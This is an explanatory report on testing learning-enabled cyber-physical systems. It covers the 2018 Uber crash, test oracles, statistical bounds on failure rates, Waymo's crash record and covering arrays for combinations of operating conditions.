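# Testing learning-enabled cyber-physical systems for corner cases: what simulation and coverage can and cannot guarantee

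## What is tested, and what a passed test shows

A cyber-physical system is a machine, such as a car, aircraft, drone or insulin pump, in which software senses and controls a physical process. For decades engineers wrote all of that software by hand, but in many newer machines they train part of it on data. The trained part is called a learned component, and is most often a neural network that turns camera or radar signals into a list of objects. A cyber-physical system that contains a learned component is called a learning-enabled system.

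Manufacturers run a finite number of tests on these systems in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads. The systems then operate for years and encounter combinations of conditions that no one tested, some of which are dangerous.

A European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risk in the relevant scenarios and over the system's lifetime. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global rules for automated driving, which include a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Whether a finite set of tests can support a claim about a system's lifetime depends on what one passed test shows, and a passed test of a learned component shows less than software engineers are used to.

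### The closed loop

A self-driving car works in a loop. Sensors measure the scene, and learned perception uses the measurements to estimate each object's position and speed and to label it, for example as a "vehicle" or "pedestrian". A planner predicts where each object will go and picks a path for the car, and a controller sets the brakes and steering. The car's movement then changes the scene that the sensors measure next. An insulin pump runs the same loop more slowly. A glucose reading leads to a dose, which affects later readings.

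Feedback often repairs errors. If the network misses a pedestrian in one camera frame, it usually gets another chance a fraction of a second later. But the loop can also let a small error grow, and a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how. A test car belonging to Uber struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Investigators at the NTSB, the US agency that examines transport accidents, reconstructed the labels and predictions from the car's own data:

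| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
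| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, but a rule later in the loop meant that whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions when predicting its path. After each change, the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing. A wrong label that stayed the same would at least have preserved that history.

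Meanwhile the car kept its speed of about 44 mph (71 km/h). According to the NTSB, the software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car at 44 mph needs roughly 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at constant speed. By this rough estimate, a correct prediction at any moment in the first three and a half seconds after detection would have left room to stop. The correct prediction came 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then delayed braking for one more second while it checked the hazard, because Uber had built in a delay to guard against false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The human operator, who was there to catch such errors, had been looking down until about a second before impact.

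The software reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. This is why testers cannot judge the system just by scoring its perception network on a set of pictures. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information can get lost or altered at every boundary between sensing, perception, planning and action, so a good benchmark result for one model does not establish that the whole system behaves safely.

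### Conditions, scenarios and verdicts

A system's operating domain, which standards call the "operational design domain", is the set of conditions in which it has approval to operate. In the industry standard SAE J3016, as quoted in *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (2022) by the French transport directorate DGITM, these conditions include environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Uber's domain in Tempe covered premapped urban and rural roads, speeds up to 45 mph, and any weather except heavy rain and snow, with no limit on lighting. The fatal crash happened within all these limits, on a dry, lit road on a designated test route.

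EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that developers write two descriptions, one for the whole system and one for the learned part. For instance, a landing aid might be approved for day and night while its camera network works only by day and another sensor takes over after dark.

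An operating domain lists what can occur, and an operational profile adds how often each thing occurs. For the stretch of road in Tempe, the NTSB obtained a one-day count of 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, compared with a daily average of 16,800 northbound vehicles. Even this partial profile was unreliable, because a nearby concert had probably inflated the pedestrian and cyclist count. A profile for an aircraft collision-avoidance system would state how often two aircraft converge at each angle, altitude and closing speed.

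A scenario describes a situation using parameters, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a value so it can be run. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three production SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night. They varied the lighting (0, 10 or 20 lux), the clothing (black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints) and the side the mannequin came from. One concrete scenario is a mannequin in white coming from the near side at 10 lux. For two aircraft, a concrete scenario would specify both flight paths and the sensor noise. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes the general set-up as a simulator in which an adversary tries to make the system fail by choosing disturbances, such as sensor noise, weather or the behaviour of other road users.

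A corner case is a rare condition or combination of conditions in which the system may fail although it handles each condition alone. Kidd and Spivey measured something very close to one. Their Subaru avoided the mannequin in 52 of 53 trials and hit it once, when it wore reflective strips at 10 lux. The car stopped for the strips in the dark and at 20 lux, and for all the other clothing at 10 lux. Kidd and Spivey ran up to three trials in each condition, ending early if the car stopped or nearly stopped twice in a row, or if it kept failing to respond. Since the Subaru failed only once, its 53 trials divide into two for each of 25 conditions and three for the condition with the failure. It therefore stopped twice and failed once in trials specified as the same concrete scenario, so something that nobody had listed as a parameter made the difference.

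Medical devices have similar corner cases. An insulin pump may handle either a late meal or a sensor that reads low because the patient is lying on it, but still give a harmful dose when both happen on the same night.

A test also needs an oracle, the person or mechanism that decides whether a run passed, so a pass shows only that the run met that oracle's criteria. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) defines a test as the subject (the system in one particular configuration), its environment, its task, and an oracle that compares actual with expected behaviour. The oracle is trivial for a sum of two numbers but harder to define for a car. If the only criterion is "no contact with the pedestrian", a car that brakes hard for every shadow would pass. Concern about such needless braking led to Uber's one-second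 delay. For two aircraft, the oracle is often a distance; for example, a run fails if they pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Birchler and colleagues note that no fully automatic solution exists and that safety metrics do not always agree with what people judge to be safe.

### Why one pass says less about a learned component

Suppose an insulin pump contains a hand-written rule that caps every dose at 10 units. A tester reads the code, finds a single comparison, and tries 9, 10 and 11. Every request below 10 runs through the same instructions, so the pass on 9 is decent evidence that 3 and 7 would pass too. Software testers call such a group of inputs an equivalence class, and the simplest form of the method uses one test per class. The inference can fail even in this simple case, because of timing or something left in memory, but anyone can check the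 reasoning behind it in the code.

A neural network gives the tester much less information. It applies the same kinds of arithmetic to every image, and it distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post using millions of numbers set during training. Many networks contain units that act as switches, outputting zero below some threshold, but nobody can match these to the groups of inputs that a tester would want to treat alike. This also makes faults hard to trace. Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models* that several networks may jointly control a car's speed, so engineers cannot trace a violated requirement to a specific place in the program.

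The requirement "no dose above 10 units" is complete, but no one has written an equally complete description of what a pedestrian looks like, covering people in wheelchairs, in carnival costumes, half hidden behind a van or pushing bicycles. Developers supply labelled examples instead, and training determines how the network behaves between them. Aviation regulators have met the same problem. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) argues that certification driven by written requirements does not suit development driven by data. Written designs can have gaps too. Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's finding that Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. That gap was in how the software assigned likely goals to people, and a reviewer could in principle have found it by reading the design.

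Inputs that look alike to a person can also get different outputs. A classifying network scores each label and the software picks the highest, so when two scores are nearly equal, a slight change in the image can change the label. In Tempe, the label for the woman crossing the road changed several times in little more than a second. Hand-written thresholds also cause sudden changes in output, but the programmer knows where they occur.

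People's sense of which conditions are harder does little to predict where a system's behaviour will jump. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, the Honda slowed for black clothing on a lit road but never for the reflective jacket or strips, which are meant to make people more visible. The Mazda cut its speed by an average of 84% for black clothing at 20 lux but only about 34% for white clothing, a figure that changed little as the light increased. Kidd and Spivey could not tell why, because they tested the cars from the outside. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports a similar spread in night-time tests by the motoring club AAA, where the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. With such systems, passing the "hard" case does not show that the "easy" ones are safe.

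If a tester draws encounters at random from the operational profile, the share that pass is still an estimate of the share that will pass in use, whatever is inside the network. But the tester cannot infer from a pass on one input that nearby inputs will also pass.

### Four claims a test campaign might support

The weakest claim is a case claim, that the system passed one concrete scenario. It records a single event, so it depends only on the oracle's verdict being correct and, for a simulated run, on the simulator correctly predicting what would have happened.

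A list claim is the broader claim that every case on a stated list passed. Its value depends on which cases the list includes. If the list consists of conditions and their combinations, it grows so fast with the number of conditions that testers soon have to choose which cases to run. Even if every case passes, the results don't show what happens between the listed values, for instance at 15 lux, or how often each case occurs.

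A rate claim sets an upper limit on how often a system fails, such as once in a given number of encounters or hours. To support it, the tester needs cases that follow the operational profile, or a known correction where they do not, and enough cases to establish the limit statistically. The claim can be true even if the system fails every time in a particular corner case, provided that case is rare enough.

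The strongest kind of claim is a region claim, which states that no failure is possible anywhere in a given region, such as any car speed between 30 and 50 km/h combined with any walking speed up to 2 metres per second. Such a region contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, so passed tests alone can never establish the claim. It also requires an argument about the untested points, for example a proven limit on how much the outcome can change between two neighbouring points. A single failure disproves a region claim, whereas it may only shift the estimate behind a rate claim.

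These claims cannot be put in one simple order, because a region claim about a small region and a rate claim about all driving cover different things. Research on testing divides the work slightly differently. In a survey of safety validation algorithms, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification and distinguish three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding a failure in a region disproves the region claim. A search that finds no failure shows only that the tested cases passed, and any stronger conclusion needs an argument about how thorough the search was.

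All four claims apply to one release, a fixed version of the software as the manufacturer deploys it. Birchler and colleagues treat a different configuration as a different test subject. The EU's wording, free of unreasonable risk over a lifetime, requires something like a rate claim that stays true as the software and the roads change.

### The crossing example

This report compares the methods using one invented example, in which a car approaches a crossing and a pedestrian steps out. The example is easy to picture but still involves the whole loop. Corso (2021) used a similar crosswalk scenario to test a driving policy in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*.

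Twenty conditions describe each simulated encounter between the car and a pedestrian, including the lighting, the pedestrian's clothing, the wetness of the road, the car's speed and the side the pedestrian comes from. Each condition has four values; for lighting, these could be darkness, 10 lux, 20 lux and daylight. Each encounter lasts 10 seconds, and the car runs the same software release in all of them. The oracle counts any contact with the pedestrian as a failure.

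In real use, the car fails in 1 of every 10 million encounters. The tester does not know this rate or the combinations of conditions in which the car fails.

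## How many failure-free miles or hours a claimed failure rate needs

The simplest evidence for a claimed failure rate is a long run without a failure. If a fleet drives some number of miles without a death, those miles support an upper limit on its death rate. A short calculation gives this limit, which is higher than most people expect.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the system fails in any one mile. If the miles are independent of each other, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). A bad car can get through a short test by luck. To guard against this, the tester picks a confidence level C, such as 95%, and makes the test so long that a car with failure rate p would get through it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

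n = −ln(1 − C) / p

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most p takes about 3/p failure-free trials, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Equivalently, after n failure-free trials the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% confidence level means that a car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty. A car that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be below the limit, because that probability also depends on how good the car was likely to be before the test.

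In the crossing example, the car fails once in 10 million encounters. A tester who simulates 1 million encounters drawn from real use has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If none occurs, the tester can claim a rate below 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. To claim the true rate, the tester would need 30 million encounters without a failure, or about nine and a half years of simulated time. The car would fail three times on average in that many encounters, so the chance of seeing no failure is 5%.

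### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to American roads, where 32,719 people died in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

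Kalra and Paddock present the 275 million as a lower bound, because even good cars will be in some fatal crashes. A fleet half as deadly as the average driver has only a 22% chance of finishing 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times safer has a 74% chance. The zero-failure test therefore rejects many cars that deserve to pass. A tester can allow for some failures, but each one makes the test longer:

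| Deaths allowed | Number that replaces 3.0 | Miles needed to show at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

The tester has to choose the row before testing starts. Moving down a row after each death gives a bad car several chances to pass, so the real confidence is below 95%.

Two other questions need far more driving. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles it would take to estimate the rate to within 20%, and how many to show that the cars are 20% better than human drivers. Their results, with the years that the same 100 cars would need, are:

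| Claim (95% confidence) | Deaths, 1.09 per 100 million miles | Reported injuries, 77 | Reported crashes, 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is at most this, after no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate is 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

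The required mileage jumps because the relative random error in an estimated failure rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of failures counted. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles.

To prove a 20% improvement, the tester has to distinguish a death rate of 0.872 from the human rate of 1.09. A fleet that really is 20% better would have only an even chance of proving it after five billion miles. An 80% chance takes the 11 billion miles in the table, or 215 billion if the improvement is 5%. These figures treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013.

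### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators set a stricter target by requiring a failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours. With continuous flying, that's about 342,000 years for one aircraft, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined the usual proposals for shortening the test, including reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix faults. These models need observed failures, which take too long to appear at these rates.

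Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by voting. The chance of all the versions failing together would be tiny if they failed independently, but experiments had already found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Showing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours takes as much testing as showing that a single system fails that rarely.

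Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a tester should believe about the next stretch of operation after t hours without a failure. Suppose that before the test the tester has no reason to prefer any failure rate λ to any other. After t clean hours, Bayes' rule makes high rates less credible, and the probability density for λ becomes t·e^(−λt). A system with rate λ survives another s hours with probability e^(−λs). Averaging over all values of λ gives

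chance of surviving s more hours = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion.

A tester who already has good reason to trust the system can support a stronger claim with the same test. In the simplest version of the calculation, prior knowledge acts like b extra hours of failure-free operation, so t + b replaces t. But for even odds of surviving the next billion hours after a 1,000-hour test, the tester must start with knowledge equivalent to 999,999,000 failure-free hours, so almost all the confidence comes from that knowledge and very little from the test.

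### What prior evidence buys

Engineers have some prior evidence from how they built the system, how it did in simulation and how earlier versions performed. This evidence is hard to put into numbers because ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. Even a prior meant to express no preference affects the answer, because giving equal weight to equal ranges of rates produces a different result from giving equal weight to each power of ten.

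Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two limited statements of prior belief from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below ε". It then finds the prior that fits those statements and gives the claim the least support. Zhao, Robu and colleagues, including Strigini, applied this method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

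For a clean test, the worst case is easy to find. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher limit that the assessor wants to claim. The least helpful prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, where a good car is most likely to have failed, and all the remaining probability just above p, where a bad car is most likely to have passed. Bayes' rule then gives

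confidence after n clean miles = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that. Solving for 95% confidence gives these distances:

| Prior confidence that the car is at least ten times safer | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 75% | 188 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

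Strong prior evidence can therefore cut the test to less than a third of RAND's 275 million miles, while weak prior evidence makes it longer. The result is also a probability that the claim is true, which the zero-failure bound does not provide. But this probability depends heavily on θ. If the assessor claims 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, the 76 million failure-free miles give 68% confidence instead of 95%. Someone has to defend the 90% before the test starts, which for a learned component means defending the simulations and other tests behind it.

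One failure can also undo much of the gain. A car with a rate close to zero would almost never be in a fatal crash, so after a crash the least helpful prior puts the probability θ on rates near zero instead of on ε, and the confidence collapses. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues also ask for a lower limit on the rate, set at the best performance anyone could reasonably expect from a machine on public roads.

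In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo considered a more ambitious kind of prior evidence, the probability that the software contains no faults at all. If that probability is 30%, the chance of operating for any length of time without a software failure is at least 30%, and failure-free testing raises this lower bound. This approach may suit a small hand-written shutdown program that engineers can check line by line, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify it for a neural network that recognises pedestrians.

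### What all these calculations assume

The test miles must follow the operational profile. Suppose 2% of a car's service miles are on snow, where it kills someone once every million miles. Snow then adds 2 deaths per 100 million service miles, nearly twice the human rate, but tests without snow would not reveal this however many miles they covered.

The software must also stay the same, because the formula applies to the miles driven by one release. The oracle must identify failures correctly. If it misses one failure in ten, the true limit on the failure rate is 11% higher than the calculated one. It can also count events that aren't software failures, such as another driver hitting the car at a red light.

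The formulas also assume that miles are independent. A fleet's miles are not fully independent, because every car runs the same software and one event can affect them all. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported that many Waymo robotaxis stopped in the road when a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put the traffic lights out. A fleet can drive millions of miles between such power cuts, so the relevant sample size for that kind of failure is the number of power cuts.

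### Waymo's record

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now driven nearly all of the 275 million miles that were out of reach in 2016. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. These miles come from a public service, so Waymo gathered the evidence after the cars were already on the road without drivers.

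Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The published rates imply about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 at the benchmark rate, and 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58. Chance alone can't plausibly explain gaps this large. Even allowing for random variation in a count as small as 3, the benchmark for serious crashes would have to be more than six times too high to account for the difference.

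The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison in July 2026, covering an earlier and shorter period of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while human drivers leave about half their crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) read the crash narratives and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

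The analysis included 22% of the 736 public-road crashes that all companies had reported with the automation engaged, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Of the included crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymos. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. With 64 crashes, random error alone leaves a range of roughly 60% to 76% around the 68% reduction.

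The IIHS study supports Waymo's general claim, but the two differ on which cities show the largest reductions. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, 87% fewer in Atlanta and 71% fewer in Phoenix. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. The two count different crashes over different years, but much of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco comes from a higher benchmark for human drivers. Waymo's own injury rate is slightly higher there than in Phoenix (0.67 against 0.56 per million miles), while the benchmark is more than three times as high (6.71 against 1.95). Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what counts as police-reportable may explain the smaller gap in the IIHS figures.

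### Objections to the comparison

Critics have found several ways the benchmark may be unfair. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo excludes freeways from its human benchmark and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Some mismatch in street type probably remains in the IIHS study too, since Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

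Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers, so they have no occupants to injure. For that reason alone, he expects robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. But empty cars can't explain the whole difference between Waymo and the benchmark. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

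The benchmark for injury crashes also corrects for the 32% that human drivers never report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so beating it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober and attentive driver.

These objections could shrink the advantage considerably. To cancel it, they would together have to explain a roughly fivefold difference in injury crashes, and nothing the critics have proposed comes close to doing so.

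Critics have a stronger case when they question what Waymo has measured. Missy Cummings of George Mason University notes that remote staff help the cars in ways the public knows little about. The safety record therefore reflects both the cars and the staff, and could change if the staffing does. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases because each has too few on its own. Liu doubts that the pooled record is a fair comparison, and Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and Cummings suspected a faulty update.

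According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Waymo's total was 170 million miles in December 2025, so the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If each new release reset the count, one release would have to stay unchanged for 16 months at that pace to collect 275 million miles.

The choice of oracle also matters. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and fault was mixed or unclear in only four. Most of these crashes give little information about rare faults in Waymo's software.

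The rules for comparing Waymo's crashes with human drivers' crashes can exclude one that a fault helped to cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo, and police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles. This rule makes the comparison fairer, but a safety engineer would want to count the crash.

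### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles to calculate one. Zipper counted two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, neither directly Waymo's fault. According to a law firm's page, Hastings and Hastings' *waymo (AV) accident statistics*, a Tesla reportedly doing about 98 mph hit vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit him.

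*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news article, counts only one death, the motorcyclist's, in federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026, but it is unclear whether its count covers all of Waymo's cities. Waymo's figures are consistent with a total of two. They imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, so at most three were fatal unless a police report was missing. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man also died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo, but that was after the June cut-off.

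Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% range from 0.09 to 2.7. The human rate of 1.09 is well inside that range. At the human rate, the same distance would produce about three deaths on average, and two or fewer 43% of the time. The record is therefore consistent with a fleet ten times safer than the average driver or twice as deadly.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used the same crashes to argue that Waymo's record is worse than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one every 64 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. But a fleet with the human rate would have two or more deaths in 127 million miles 47% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. The comparison also mixes units. When two human-driven cars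 collide and one person dies, the national figure divides that one death by the miles of both cars, whereas Waymo's count includes every fatal crash that one of its cars is in. Human-driven cars are therefore in fatal crashes more often than once every 80 million miles.

Counting only deaths that Waymo caused would bring its total to zero and, by the rule of three, give an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. This limit is almost exactly the human death rate, but the two are not comparable because the human rate includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light.

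The result for serious injuries, a 95% reduction, is much stronger than the result for deaths. It would justify assuming that deaths have also fallen by 95% if deaths made up the same share of serious crashes for Waymo as for human drivers. Waymo's three serious crashes, which should include the two known fatal ones, are far too few to check this.

Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will be possible at around 2 billion miles. By RAND's formula, if a fleet were about 40% safer than human drivers, that distance would give an 80% chance of proving it. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would drive that far in eight and a half years, or sooner as the fleet grows, but those miles would again come from many different releases.

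## Counting and covering combinations of operating conditions

A fleet on public roads usually needs millions of encounters to meet a combination of conditions that comes up once in ten million. A tester who lists the conditions in advance can set up the rare combinations on purpose. How much this achieves depends on how complete the list is and how many of its combinations the tester can run.

### From an operating domain to a list of values

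The standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) catalogues operating conditions for automated driving in three main groups. Scenery is everything fixed in place, such as lanes, road surfaces, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, illumination and the vehicle's data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself. The catalogue has no separate heading for pedestrians' clothing, although Kidd and Spivey found that clothing can determine whether a car brakes.

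Scenario designers often arrange operating conditions in layers. The German research project PEGASUS used a model that now has six layers: the shape of the road, roadside objects and signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. A designer can then keep the road and traffic the same and change only the weather.

ISO describes four levels of detail for scenarios. In the crossing example, the functional scenario is the sentence "A car approaches a crossing at night and a pedestrian steps out." The abstract scenario is the same description in a formal language that software can read. The logical scenario adds ranges, such as a car speed of 20 to 60 km/h and a walking speed of 0.5 to 2.5 m/s. A concrete scenario has one value from each range, such as 40 km/h and 1.4 m/s.

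Testers call each operating condition a factor. A factor that varies over a continuous range has infinitely many possible values, so the tester divides the range into bands and picks one value to represent each band.

### How many combinations there are

The crossing example's 20 factors, with four values each, give 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At ten seconds per encounter, running them all once would take about 350,000 years of simulated time. Splitting every band in two, so that each factor has eight values, multiplies the number of combinations by about a million. *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Aliashrafi Jodat, 2026) gives this kind of growth as the reason exhaustive testing of cyber-physical systems is typically infeasible.

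These counts apply only if every factor stays fixed for the whole encounter, but people change what they are doing. If a pedestrian can stand still, walk or run during each second of a ten-second encounter, that pedestrian has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories. Two pedestrians have about 3.5 billion joint histories. Combining one pedestrian's histories with the 20 fixed factors gives about 65 quadrillion tests.

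### Covering arrays

Testers need far fewer tests if each failure depends on only a few factors. Suppose the car always fails when the pedestrian wears black and the road is wet, whatever values the other 18 factors take. Any test with black clothing on a wet road will then reveal the fault.

In t-way testing, the tester chooses a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. Mathematicians call such a set a covering array and t its strength. NIST, the US standards institute, explains the idea with four factors that have two values each. There are 16 full combinations, but five tests are enough to cover all the pairs. With conditions from the crossing example, NIST's array becomes:

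| Test | Light | Clothing | Road | Pedestrian comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark | black | dry | near side |
| 2 | dark | white | wet | far side |
| 3 | lit | black | wet | far side |
| 4 | lit | white | dry | far side |
| 5 | lit | white | wet | near side |

The array covers every pair of values if each pair of columns contains all four combinations. For light and clothing, test 1 has dark with black, test 2 dark with white, test 3 lit with black, and tests 4 and 5 lit with white. The other five pairs of columns also contain all four combinations.

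Five is the proven minimum number of tests needed to cover all 24 pairs of values. Each test contains six pairs, so four tests would be enough only if no pair repeated, but any four tests repeat at least one pair. Without test 5, for example, no test would include a pedestrian coming from the near side on a lit road.

The five tests contain only 20 of the 32 possible triples. No test combines black clothing, a wet road and darkness. A car that fails only when those three conditions coincide would pass every test, even though the tests cover 100% of the pairs.

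### How large the arrays get

With 20 four-valued factors, there are 190 ways to choose two factors and 16 ways to set them, which makes 3,040 pairs of values. Each test contains 190 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 21 as the minimum for seven four-valued factors, and adding factors can't lower the minimum, so 20 factors need at least 21 tests.

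Extending a smaller array gives an upper limit on the number of tests needed. Colbourn (2013) printed 26 tests that cover all pairs of 15 four-valued factors, and recommends building large arrays out of small ones. A simple way to extend these tests to 20 factors is to give factors 16 to 20 the same values as factors 1 to 5 in every test. Factor 16 then forms all the necessary pairs with factor 2, for example, because factor 1 already did. The only pairs still missing are those where a factor and its copy have different values. Twelve more tests supply them, one for each ordered choice of two different values, with the first 15 factors all taking the first value and the last five all taking the second. So 38 tests cover all the pairs in the crossing example.

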